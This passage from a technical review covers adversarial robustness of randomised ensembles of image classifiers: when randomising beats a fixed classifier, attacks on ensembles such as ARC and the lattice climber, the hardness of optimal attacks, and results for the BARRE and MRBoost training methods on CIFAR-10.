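Gnecco Heredia and colleagues contrast the ring with four equally common points of different classes. The balls around points 1, 2 and 3 all share a location, and the ball around point 4 overlaps only the one around point 3. A fixed classifier can be robust at points 2 and 4, so its risk is 1/2. A randomised classifier does no better, because q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₄ ≤ 1 limit the sum of all four to 2 out of a possible 4.

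If points 1, 2 and 3 no longer share a common location but still overlap in pairs, they form the triangle from the first example. The gap stays at zero because q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1 and q₃ + q₄ ≤ 1 still limit the sum to 2. The gap becomes positive when every set of points without a conflict holds less than half the data, for example when point 4 holds a tenth and each of the others holds three tenths. Whether randomising helps therefore depends on both the conflicts and how common each input is.

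### What a gap requires

For the gap to be positive, the conflicts must contain at least one of three structures:

- **A missing clique.** Every two points in some set conflict, but the whole set is not a hyperedge because the balls have no common location. The triangle is an example.
- **An odd hole.** An odd number of points, at least five, form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours.
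- **An odd anti-hole.** An odd number of points, at least five, form a ring in which each conflicts with all the others except its two neighbours. With five points, this is the same structure as an odd hole.

Rings with an even number of points do not create a gap on their own, because a fixed classifier can be robust at alternate points. If the points have equal shares, this achieves the randomised optimum of 1/2.

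The proof by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues splits the gap into two parts by supposing that every set of points in pairwise conflict also has a common location. The first part is how much this would lower the best randomised accuracy, which is zero if there are no missing cliques. The second part is the gap that would remain. A theorem about perfect graphs implies that this part is zero if the conflict graph is perfect, meaning that it has no odd holes or odd anti-holes. Conversely, if a set of points has a missing clique, an odd hole or an odd anti-hole, some distribution of the data over those points produces a positive gap.

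Two-class data cannot have any of these structures. Only points with different labels conflict, so a walk along the edges alternates between the two classes and can return to its start only after an even number of steps. This rules out odd holes and triangles, and therefore also the larger odd anti-holes, which all contain triangles. At most two points can all conflict with one another, and two conflicting points always have a common location. The gap is therefore zero, in agreement with the threshold theorem.

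The answer also depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ the balls are boxes, and if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point, because in each coordinate the box with the highest lower limit overlaps the box with the lowest upper limit. Missing cliques therefore cannot occur, so the triangle is a counterexample under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞, the norm that most CIFAR-10 tests use. Odd holes and anti-holes can still occur. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an anti-hole of seven points in seven dimensions under ℓ∞. If the points are equally common, a fixed classifier can be robust at two of them, for a risk of 5/7. A randomised classifier can return the correct label with probability 1/3 everywhere, for a risk of 2/3, so the gap is just under 5 percentage points.

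Software can check for the three structures in polynomial time, but deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, which makes a fast general method very unlikely.

### How large the gap can be

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues extend the triangle to K classes by placing one point per class at distance 1 along its own axis in K-dimensional space. At an ℓ2 budget of 1/√2, the balls around any two points touch, but no three balls have a point in common. A fixed classifier can be robust at only one point, while a randomised one can be right half the time at every point, so the gap in risk is 1/2 − 1/K. With ten classes, the lowest risk is 90% for a fixed classifier and 50% for a randomised one. This gap is also sensitive to the budget. When the budget is about 15% larger, any three balls have a common point, so the best randomised risk rises to 67% and the gap falls from 40 percentage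 points to 23.

The other construction works in every ℓp norm with p > 1, including ℓ∞, and avoids missing cliques. It starts with a graph without triangles, such as the ring of five, and repeatedly replaces it with six linked copies of itself. Each step multiplies the number of points by six but the largest conflict-free set by at most four, so the bound on the best fixed accuracy shrinks by a third. No triangles appear, so a randomised classifier can always be right half the time. Starting from the ring, one step gives 30 points and a fixed accuracy of at most 27%, and five steps give 38,880 points and a limit of about 5%. Under ℓ∞, the method for placing the points uses one dimension per point, so the five-step example needs 38,880 dimensions, far more than the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. An arrangement with fewer dimensions may exist.

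No data can produce a gap above 1/2, and a tighter limit is the best randomised risk itself. Under the best randomised classifier, no two points with qᵢ above 1/2 conflict, because the values at two conflicting points add up to at most 1. A fixed classifier can therefore be robust at all of these points. At every other point, the randomised classifier errs at least half the time under attack, so the best fixed risk is at most twice the best randomised risk. For example, if some randomised classifier has a risk of 1%, some fixed classifier has a risk of at most 2%.

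### Limits computed for real images

Dai and colleagues solved the linear programme for an ℓ2 attacker on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows the lowest possible risk for telling apart the digits 1, 4 and 7.

| ℓ2 budget | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | 1,000 test images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
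| 3.5 | 25.9% | 22.8% | 21.8% |
| 4 | not reported | 40.8% | 39.9% |

These are risks for randomised classifiers, so by the argument above the randomisation gap on the full training set is at most 0.45 points at a budget of 2 and 2.6 points at a budget of 2.5. The risks are higher on the full training set because more images create more conflicts. A finite sample therefore tends to understate the lowest possible risk over all the images a classifier might receive.

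With all ten classes, the number of hyperedges makes the computation slow. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 4, the programme took about three minutes with pairs alone and almost three hours with triples, and it did not finish within a day when the team added sets of four. Leaving out the larger hyperedges removes constraints on the defender, so the result is still a lower bound on the risk. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) bound the resulting error in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*. If the best attack brings points together only in groups of up to three, keeping just the pairs lowers the computed risk by at most half the mass of the triples, with points that land together counted only once. In the triangle with a common location, that mass is 1/3, so the bound is 1/6, which is exactly the difference between the risk of 2/3 with the triple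 and 1/2 with pairs alone.

On real images, leaving out triples and sets of four made almost no difference at moderate budgets. Dai and colleagues found 3 million triples and 10 million sets of four on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, but adding them did not change the bound. In the three-class problems, triples made a difference only once the risk exceeded about 40%.

The team also calculated an upper limit on the best fixed classifier's risk. The method puts the images in a random order and keeps each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with. The kept images don't conflict with each other, so a fixed classifier can be robust at all of them, and a formula gives their expected share of the data. At small budgets, this upper limit nearly meets the lower bound for randomised classifiers, so randomising could reduce the risk only slightly. The upper limit rises sharply from a budget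 of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, and beyond those budgets the two limits no longer show whether randomising would help.

At larger budgets on MNIST, the programme with pairs alone gave many images a probability of about 1/2. This doesn't prove a gap, because odd holes and missing cliques would produce this pattern, but so would even rings, where a fixed classifier does equally well. Dai and colleagues came closer to proof with artificial data, sampling 1,000 points from each of three round clusters centred 3 units from the origin. A natural three-way fixed classifier had the lowest possible risk up to a budget of 2.3 or 2.5, depending on the clusters' spread, but not at larger budgets. This looks like the triangle with each corner spread into a cluster, although the comparison covered only that classifier and one that always returns the same label.

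### The usual budgets

At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, the computed limits imply that the gap is practically zero. Dai and colleagues give a lowest possible risk of 0 at ℓ2 budgets of 1 and 2. If this value is exact, no two training images with different labels are within a distance of 4 of each other, so the conflict graph has no edges and cannot contain any of the three structures. This result applies to both standard budgets, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞, because neither allows a perturbation longer than 2 in ℓ2. The zeros may be rounded, since the paper also gives 0 for MNIST at a budget of 2, where its table has 0.45% for three digits. But the gap cannot exceed the best randomised risk, so it would be at least as close to zero.

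This answers the question for arbitrary classifiers on the CIFAR-10 training images, including classifiers that simply memorise the label of every ball. Trained networks do far worse than that limit. On three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues could not get the training risk much below 60% with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, at a perturbation budget where the lowest possible risk is close to 0. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested. The networks' errors therefore come mainly from the limits of training and architecture rather than from conflicts between the classes. Choosing at random among trained networks may still beat each of them, but it then makes up for those limits, and a better fixed classifier exists.

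The number of classes also matters in another way to a defender who already has an ensemble and can combine only its members' labels. Two inputs conflict if the attacker can make the members return the same combination of labels on both, however far apart the inputs are. Suppose there are two members and three equally common inputs with labels A, B and C. The attacker can obtain (A, B) or (C, A) on the first input, (A, B) or (B, C) on the second, and (B, C) or (C, A) on the third. Choosing one of the two members at random, with equal probability, gives the right label half the time on every input. A fixed rule must give each combination a single label. Since every two inputs conflict, it can be robust on at most one of the three, so its risk is at least 2/3.

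A defender with a CIFAR-10 ensemble therefore cannot rely on the two-class guarantee that some vote is at least as robust as the draw, even though the images do not conflict. A weaker guarantee holds for any number of classes, namely that a vote weighted by the drawing probabilities has at most twice the draw's risk. A rule that also uses the members' scores can distinguish inputs that receive the same labels from the members, and may do better than either the vote or the draw.

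## Whether the attacker can find the shared perturbation

Using a randomly drawn ensemble member improves robustness only at inputs where no single perturbation fools every vulnerable member. If two members' vulnerability regions overlap but an evaluator's attack misses the overlap and fools only one of them, the input will wrongly look like a matching-pennies configuration, in which each member can be fooled but no single perturbation fools both.

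Suppose one perturbation fools both of two networks on half of all images, and neither network can be fooled on the other half. If the classifier picks one of the two networks at random with equal probability, its robust accuracy is 50%. If an attack fails to find the shared perturbation on 20% of all images and fools only one network there, the measured robust accuracy is 60%. If it fools neither network on those images, the measured robust accuracy is 70%. This overestimate can grow with the number of networks, because an attack that fools only one of M equally likely networks gives a measured risk of 1/M at an input where the true risk may be 1.

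### Following the gradient of the average loss

The standard attack on a single network is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the network's loss fastest, returns to the nearest permitted point if the step leaves the ε-ball, and repeats. To attack a random draw, Pinot and colleagues averaged the members' losses, weighted by their probabilities, and followed the gradient of the average.

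If the loss were the error count, its average would equal the attacker's success rate. But gradient methods need a smooth substitute, and the average of a smooth loss can be highest at a point where every member is still correct. Take two linear members whose boundaries are both at distance 1 from the input, with perpendicular normals. Each member's loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the input's remaining distance to that member's boundary and becomes negative once the input crosses it. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.2, two perturbations compare as follows.

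| Direction of the perturbation | Loss of f₁ | Loss of f₂ | Average loss | Members fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the boundary of f₁ | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.56 | f₁ |
| Halfway between the two boundaries | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | none |

An attack that starts at the input and follows the second direction misses both of the perturbations that each fool half of an even draw. If the angle between the normals is θ, a step of length ε in this middle direction brings the input ε·cos(θ/2) closer to each boundary. The step therefore fools both members once ε reaches r/cos(θ/2), the joint length from the earlier section on boundaries, and fools neither member when ε is smaller. In this symmetrical case, the risk estimated from this attack is 0 throughout the range of budgets that gives matching pennies, where the true risk is 1/2.

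*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), an earlier paper by Dbouk and Shanbhag, explains the failure for any number of linear members. The averaged gradient is always a blend of the members' weight vectors, with positive coefficients. Each step of the attack is therefore the step that PGD would take against a single linear classifier with the blended weights, and that classifier may not be in the ensemble. The blend can also be zero. In the example by Meunier and colleagues with points on a line, the gradients of f₁ and f₂ at 0 are equal and opposite, so an attack that starts there never moves, even though moving the point in either direction would fool one of the two classifiers.

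Averaging the members' outputs before computing the loss does not help. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show in *Lattice Climber Attack* that the resulting gradient is still a blend of all the members' gradients.

### Attacking one member at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC (attacking randomised ensembles of classifiers) to avoid this problem. For linear members with two labels, it makes one pass over the ensemble:

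1. Sort the members by their probability of being drawn, highest first, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next member, compute the distance to its boundary and the direction that reaches the boundary soonest.
3. Add a multiple of this direction to the current perturbation and rescale the sum to length ε. The multiple is large enough for the result to fool this member whenever its boundary lies within the budget.
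4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the ensemble's expected accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the remaining members.

The method is greedy. It accepts any change that is no worse at the time and never backtracks. If all the members label an input correctly and the attacker can fool at least one of them, ARC is certain to fool at least one, because in step 3 the first vulnerable member on the list always yields a perturbation that lowers the expected accuracy. Averaging gradients does not guarantee this, as the table shows.

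For neural networks, ARC replaces each member with a linear approximation around the current point, takes a short step by the same rules, and repeats. The guarantee for linear members does not apply to neural networks. With many labels, each member has many boundaries to compare. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that considering only four of them at each step made the attack more than 14 times faster on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, without making it less accurate.

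### BAT and its re-evaluation

The best-known defence that ARC defeated is boosted adversarial training (BAT), which Pinot and colleagues built on their theorem about mixing a classifier with the best reply to its attacker. They trained a first network adversarially, using a 20-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Then they perturbed the training images to fool that network and trained a second network on the perturbed images, without any further attack. They chose the probability of drawing each network by trying a range of values, and their published results use 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

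Pinot and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 55% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, compared with 42% and 26% for a single adversarially trained network. Their evaluation was careful by the standards of the time. The attack used the exact probabilities of the two members instead of estimating them by sampling, and it ran for 100 steps, five times as many as in training. They warned that better attacks always turn up and called for defences with proofs.

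Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT ensembles with five network designs and again used the averaged-gradient attack to search for the best probabilities. The search consistently gave the first network a probability of about 0.9 and the second about 0.1. The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The "ceiling" column is calculated from the single network's figure, as explained below.

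| Network | Adversarially trained network alone | Ceiling for the ensemble | BAT, averaged gradient | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 51.1% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 54.3% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 54.1% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 56.6% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 56.7% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Under ARC, every ensemble is less robust than its first member. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, ARC also reduced the robust accuracy of a BAT ensemble of two ResNet-18 networks from 35.92% to 19.54%, below the single network's 24.33%. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and measured robustness with ARC, using the first network alone was always best. The weak attack had distorted the search for probabilities as well as the final measurement. Zhang and colleagues independently broke BAT in 2022.

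Simple arithmetic would have revealed the problem without a new attack. The first ResNet-20 misclassifies 54.34% of the images under ordinary PGD. An attacker can reuse those perturbations against the ensemble, which picks this network with probability 0.9, so the ensemble's error rate is at least 0.9 × 54.34% = 48.9%. Its robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed 51.1%, which makes the averaged-gradient figure of 61.10% and the other four in that column impossible. The original 55% is also too high if BAT's first member was as robust as the network it was compared with, which had 42% robust accuracy. The ensemble picks that member with probability 0.8, so the ceiling would be 1 − 0.8 × 58% = 53.6%.

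If the 45.66% is right, the first network alone contributes 0.9 × 45.66% = 41.1% to the ensemble's robust accuracy, and no attack can push the ensemble below that. ARC reduced it to 40.71%, so PGD must have slightly overestimated the robustness of even the single network. The ensemble therefore gained practically nothing from matching-pennies inputs. This fits the theorem on two members, because a network trained without a defence is nearly always too weak to help.

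Searching longer with the averaged gradient made the attack weaker. On the ResNet-20 ensemble, measured accuracy was 61.10% with a plain start, 62.80% with a random start and 62.95% with ten random restarts. Restarts keep the perturbation with the highest average loss, which may not be the one that fools the most members, as in the example with two linear members. If accuracy rises as an attack gets more computation, there is reason to suspect that the attack is flawed.

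### When one member at a time is too few

ARC's order of work suits inputs where the members' errors lie in different directions, but it can fail where those errors overlap slightly. In the example with two perpendicular boundaries at distance 1, an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is enough to cross both boundaries by moving along the middle direction. ARC instead begins by moving 1.5 towards the boundary of f₁. To ensure that it also fools f₂, it then adds about 3.1 units in the perpendicular direction and rescales the sum to length 1.5. The result moves the input 1.35 towards the boundary of f₂ but only 0.66 towards that of f₁, so it fools f₂ but no longer fools f₁. ARC therefore ends with a risk of 1/2, although the true risk is 1.

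| ℓ2 budget | True risk of an even draw | Averaged gradient | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from 1 up to 1.41 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| from 1.41 up to about 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| above about 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues compared the two attacks in the angle experiment mentioned earlier, with two equally distant linear boundaries and a fixed ℓ2 budget of 1. The averaged gradient did better when the normals pointed in similar directions, and ARC did better when they diverged. The same rules can be used to calculate the results for boundaries at distance 1 and a budget of 1.5. Both attacks are then optimal when the angle between the normals is below about 79°, only the averaged gradient is optimal between about 79° and 96°, and only ARC is optimal above about 96°.

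An evaluator who runs only one of the two attacks will therefore overestimate the robustness of some ensembles. Running both and keeping the more damaging perturbation for each image corrects this for two equally distant linear members, but not for larger ensembles, where the best perturbation may fool several members but not all of them.

### Groups of members that fall together

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe what an attack on a larger ensemble should find by listing, for each input, the groups of members that one perturbation can fool together. These groups form a lattice when ordered by inclusion (strictly, a lower semilattice, because the intersection of any two groups is also in the list, but a group containing both may not be). The attacker starts at the bottom, with the empty group, and moves up by adding members.

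The formal definition counts only perturbations that fool every member of a group and no other classifier. Under this definition, the list may not be a lattice, because every perturbation that fools member 1 may also fool member 2. Counting all perturbations that fool the whole group, whether or not they fool other classifiers, fixes this, and the proof relies on this broader reading.

They define three properties that an attack can have:

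- **Effective:** it fools some group whenever the attacker can increase the ensemble's error at all. ARC has this property for linear members with two labels.
- **Maximal:** it fools a group to which no further member can be added.
- **Optimal:** it fools the group with the largest total probability.

Suppose an ensemble draws four members with probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. One perturbation fools members 1, 2 and 3, another fools 1 and 4, another fools 3 and 4, and no larger combination is possible. An effective attack might stop after fooling member 2, for a risk of 0.1. A maximal attack fools one of the three combinations, for a risk of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.6 respectively. The optimal attack fools members 1 and 4, even though another perturbation fools three members.

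The lattice climber attack looks for a maximal group of members that one perturbation can fool. It keeps a pool of members that the current perturbation fools and tries to add the others one by one, usually starting with the most probable. For each candidate, it searches for a perturbation that fools the whole enlarged pool. If it finds one, it adds the candidate to the pool. Otherwise, it drops the candidate and keeps the previous perturbation. At first, the attack resembles ARC because it follows the gradient of one member. As the pool grows, it behaves more like the averaged-gradient attack, but it averages only over members that a single perturbation can probably fool.

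The search uses a different loss, taken from Perdomo and Singer. Each member that still labels the input correctly adds the margin by which its score is right, and members that are already wrong add nothing. The attack therefore cannot lower the loss by making a fooled member even more wrong at the expense of the others. For linear members, the summed loss is convex and equals zero exactly when the attack has fooled the whole pool, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

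Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that the attack is maximal for linear members with two labels, but the proof in their appendix has a gap. It treats the sum as if it could take only finitely many values. The margins vary continuously, so a run of the stated length may end just short of the last boundary. If some perturbation makes every member strictly wrong, requiring each member to be wrong by a small margin would close the gap, but the number of steps would then depend on how large that margin can be.

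For two members, trying the more probable one first also makes the attack optimal, but for three it may not. Suppose the members' probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the attacker can fool either member 1 alone or members 2 and 3 together. The attack starts with member 1 and stops there, reaching a risk of 0.4 instead of the optimal 0.6.

### Results on trained networks

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues ran the three attacks on publicly available CIFAR-10 ensembles and on several they trained themselves. The table gives the robust accuracy of a random draw at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. BARRE is Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method for random draws. All the networks are ResNet-20 except those in the last row.

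| Training method | Members | Averaged gradient | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVERGE | 3 | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| GAL | 3 | 14.5% | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| GAL | 8 | 3.9% | 11.7% | 15.9% |
| ADP | 3 | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 47.2% | 47.7% | 42.4% |
| BARRE | 5 | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |
| MRBoost (ResNet-18) | 5 | 47.1% | 51.4% | 46.5% |

The lattice climber had the lowest computation limit. For a five-member ensemble, its 50 iterations need at most 750 gradient computations per image. ARC had up to 4,000, and the averaged-gradient attack had up to 2,500 for each of its five restarts.

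DVERGE is the clearest example of an ensemble that appears robust because the attack misses perturbations shared by its members. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three DVERGE networks from the same public collection. Each labelled about 87% of the images correctly under perturbations made for another member, but none under perturbations made for itself. If one of the three is drawn at random with equal probability, an attacker who uses only perturbations made for a single member would therefore measure an accuracy of about 58%. The averaged gradient lowered this to 43.36%, and ARC lowered it to 14.88%. In the later tests, which averaged over three training runs at a slightly smaller budget, the lattice climber lowered it to 1.9%. If the draw was also even in those tests, each image that at least one network still labelled correctly added at least a third of an image to the accuracy. Such images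 made up at most 5.7% of the total, so a single perturbation fooled all three networks on more than 94% of the images. Hardly any images were therefore matching-pennies configurations, although the transfer rates had suggested that nearly all were.

No single attack was strongest against every ensemble. The averaged gradient was the strongest against the ADP ensembles at this budget, plausibly because ADP does not push the members' gradients apart. It also beat the other attacks by a wide margin on eight GAL networks, whose gradients differ near the image although they share vulnerabilities farther from it. ARC was designed to replace the averaged gradient but was weaker than it against several adversarially trained ensembles. This fits the evidence that robust networks have similar gradients, so moving in one direction makes progress against all of them.

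For the nine ensembles built from more robust networks, the lattice climber lowered measured accuracy by an average of 4.9 points more than ARC did, and by at least 3.8 points more in every case. Meunier and colleagues found a gain of little more than 1 point for their mixtures. Comparing a random draw with a single network means little if the attack on the draw overstates the draw's accuracy by several times that gain.

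Training on a better attack can produce a less robust ensemble. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues found that ensembles trained on perturbations from ARC and from the lattice climber were less robust than those trained using averaged gradients. Dbouk and Shanbhag had seen the same with ARC, so they used averaged gradients to train BARRE. Neither observation has a settled explanation.

### Why the best attack is hard to compute

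For linear members, finding one perturbation that fools a given group is easy, because the perturbation only has to satisfy a list of linear inequalities and stay inside a ball. Choosing which group to fool is difficult. Meunier and colleagues reported in 2021 that finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard even when the members are linear.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a short proof that finding the best attack is NP-hard when there are two labels and each ensemble member is equally likely to be drawn. They start from a known NP-hard problem, which asks whether at least a given share of a list of linear inequalities can hold at the same time. For each inequality, they create a linear member that errs exactly where the inequality holds. They choose a perturbation budget large enough to reach every region formed by the decision boundaries. The highest error a perturbation can cause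 then equals the largest share of inequalities that can hold together, so a fast method for finding the best attack would also solve the inequality problem.

Deciding whether a single perturbation can fool every neural network in a fixed ensemble is NP-hard. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) prove this in *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, starting from the known result that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network maps any point of one box into another box. They turn each condition on the inputs and outputs into a classifier that errs exactly when the condition holds, so one perturbation fools all the classifiers only if it meets all the conditions. The difficulty comes from the networks themselves and does not require a large ensemble.

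### Exact verification

Exact answers are still possible for small cases, even though the problem is NP-hard. Gross and colleagues write the problem as a list of conditions and give it to a solver, which either returns the perturbations and their probabilities or proves that no attack reaches a chosen error rate. One version uses the SMT solver Z3, which checks whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. This version is complete, meaning that it would always give an answer eventually, but it scaled only to small examples. The other version is a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it runs on the Gurobi optimiser. Gross and colleagues call its results promising. Their tests used two-class networks trained on handwritten digits and German traffic signs.

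In their game, the attacker commits to a probability distribution over attacks, and the defender then uses the member with the lowest expected error. They call an ensemble robust at a level α if every permitted distribution leaves some member with an error below α. Because the order of play does not matter once both sides randomise, this is equivalent to there being some set of probabilities for choosing among the members that gives an adversarial risk below α. A proof of robustness therefore guarantees that such probabilities exist, but not that the defender is using them.

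Gross and colleagues prove that the attacker never needs more than (n + 1)ᴹ different attacks for n data points and M members, which keeps the search finite. With two members and 100 images, the bound is 10,201 attacks. This is very loose, since a standard result about games with finitely many moves implies that the attacker has an optimal distribution over at most M attacks, or two in this case.

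### Whether hardness protects the defender

Experience with single networks suggests that an attacker can do serious damage without computing the best perturbation. Attacking a single network is also NP-hard, yet PGD lowered the accuracy of the undefended CIFAR-10 network tested by Pinot and colleagues from 88% to 0%. Hardness results concern worst cases, while an attacker needs only a good perturbation for an ordinary image.

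The hardness for linear members also depends on the ensemble being large. Five members form only 31 non-empty groups, and an attacker can check each one with a standard convex method. Most ensembles in published tests have between two and eight members. With neural networks, the checks are no longer exact, but there are still few of them.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues list several randomised defences that also looked strong until someone adapted the attack to them, including random pruning of a network and random transformations of the input. One of these, Barrage of Random Transforms, had impressive results on ImageNet and went unbroken for three years. Ensembles trained to have different gradients seemed robust largely because the attack had difficulty finding adversarial perturbations.

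For ensembles of adversarially trained networks, a stronger attack took away about 5 points, not 40, because most of the robustness comes from the individual members. The matching penny gap limits any further drop, because a better joint attack can remove only the robustness above the members' average. For the five MobileNetV1 networks described earlier, that excess is at most 6.94 points if the figures for the single networks are right.

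## What trained ensembles have achieved

A random draw helps only if training keeps each member robust and makes the members fail under different perturbations. BARRE (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) aims to do both. MRBoost, published a year earlier, trains members similarly but averages their scores. Comparing the two on the same networks gives some idea of how much a random draw, a fixed rule and a larger single network each help in practice.

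### How BARRE trains a member

BARRE builds the ensemble one network at a time:

1. Train the first network by ordinary adversarial training.
2. Start the next network from a copy of the previous one's weights, and add it to the ensemble with equal drawing probabilities.
3. For each batch of training images, search for perturbations that raise the average loss of all the networks so far, including the new one. Train only the new network on the perturbed images.
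4. Every ten epochs (passes through the training images), recompute the drawing probabilities. With two or three members, this means comparing the few candidates that can be optimal. With more, it takes ten rounds of the subgradient method.
5. After 100 epochs, freeze the network and return to step 2.

The training steps are based on the risk of a two-member ensemble that picks each member with equal probability. This risk is (η₁ + η₂ − p₁)/2, where η₁ and η₂ are the members' risks and p₁ is the share of matching-pennies inputs. Training should therefore lower η₁ and η₂ and raise p₁. Step 1 lowers η₁. The second network starts as a copy of a robust one, which keeps η₂ low, and then trains on perturbations that are effective against the pair.

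Each attack step needs a gradient from every network added so far, so the fifth member takes about five times as much computation to train as the first. Training all five takes roughly 15 times the computation of training one, compared with 5 times for five networks trained separately.

### The game behind MRBoost

*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats a weighted vote among classifiers as a game between two players. The vote's margin at a perturbed image is the share of votes for the true label minus the largest share for any wrong label. One player chooses the voting weights to make the smallest margin as large as possible, while the other chooses the training image, wrong label and perturbation that minimize the margin. If the first player can keep the smallest margin above zero, the vote labels every training image correctly under every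 permitted perturbation.

MRBoost's game is close to the game behind a random draw. With two labels, the margin at an image equals 1 minus twice the probability that a randomly drawn member errs there, so raising the margin is the same as lowering the draw's risk at that image. But MRBoost's game concerns the worst training image, while adversarial risk is an average over all of them.

Suppose the attacker can fool any one of three members at an image, but no perturbation fools two. An equal vote is then always right, with a margin of at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, although each member alone has a risk of 1. With two members in a matching-pennies configuration, the vote can tie, so the margin is zero.

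Zhang and colleagues prove that such a vote exists exactly when, for every weighting of the perturbed images and wrong labels, some available classifier returns the true label more often than the wrong one by a fixed amount. The three members meet this condition because at least two of them are right at every perturbed image, so under any weighting at least one member is right on at least two thirds of the total weight. An earlier boosting method by Abernethy and colleagues requires a stronger condition, that each classifier withstand every perturbation of an image, which none of the three does. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no boosting method can guarantee perfect robustness on the training images under a weaker condition than theirs.

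Their algorithm for the game assigns a weight to every perturbed image. In each round, it adds the classifier with the lowest weighted error, then raises the weights of the perturbed images that the classifiers chosen so far misclassify. The bound on the remaining error grows with the number of input values and shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so it gives no guarantee for five networks on CIFAR-10 images.

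MRBoost's version for neural networks is simpler and closely resembles BARRE. Each new network starts from its predecessor's weights and trains on perturbations that attack the whole ensemble, including the new network. However, MRBoost's perturbations attack the networks' combined scores, while BARRE's attack the random choice of network. BARRE also adjusts the probability of choosing each network.

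### Results for random draws

Dbouk and Shanbhag compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked every classifier with a version of ARC that goes through the members in random order. The table gives the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network and of random draws from three kinds of ensemble. Each ensemble has five members, except the ResNet-18 ensembles, which have four.

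| Network | One network | Trained independently | MRBoost | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 46.66% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 48.91% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 51.82% | 52.13% |

All the ensembles beat the single network, by 2.7 to 5.4 points. Drawing among independently trained networks, which differ only in their random starting weights, gives between 70% and 91% of BARRE's improvement. BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6 points but takes about three times the training.

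The members' own accuracies, which Dbouk and Shanbhag also give, make it possible to separate the matching penny gap from the strength of the members. For ResNet-20, the calculation gives:

| | Average robust accuracy of members | Expected gap | Robust accuracy of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently | 42.08% | 3.69 points | 45.77% |
| BARRE | 39.82% | 7.53 points | 47.35% |

BARRE doubled the gap, but its members were more than 2 points less robust on average, and the fifth reached only 37.01% on its own. The theory describes this trade-off, and here the gain from variety outweighed the loss in individual robustness.

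On unperturbed images, the draw's accuracy should equal the average accuracy of its members. The BARRE results match this, since the five members' average and the draw's measured accuracy are both 76.28%.

The results under attack are less certain because ARC is not the strongest attack on these ensembles. The lattice climber later reduced a five-member BARRE ensemble's accuracy by 3.8 points more than ARC did at a slightly smaller budget. Visiting the members in random order may already account for some of that difference, since it lowered the ResNet-20 ensemble's accuracy from 48.05% to 47.35%. If the rest of the drop applies here too, BARRE's lead over the single ResNet-20 shrinks from 5.4 points to about 2, and the independently trained ensemble could lose its lead.

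### How rare matching-pennies inputs were

The BARRE ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks has a risk of 0.527. Five members with a risk of 0.58 each, the risk of the first network, could in principle bring the draw down to 0.58/5, or about 0.116. The ensemble therefore covered only about 12% of the distance from a single network to that limit. (With the members' actual risks, the limit is 0.126.)

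For a two-member ensemble that chooses each member with equal probability, p₁, the share of images in a matching-pennies configuration, equals twice the ensemble's robust accuracy minus the sum of the members' robust accuracies. Two BARRE members had a robust accuracy of 44.38% together and 41.99% and 41.18% separately, so p₁ was 88.76 − 83.17, or about 5.6%. The same calculation gives 5.9% for MobileNetV1 and 5.8% for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the shares are between 2.4% and 4.3%. The paper does not report these shares. They are calculated from its accuracies and are exact only if the attacks found an adversarial perturbation wherever one exists.

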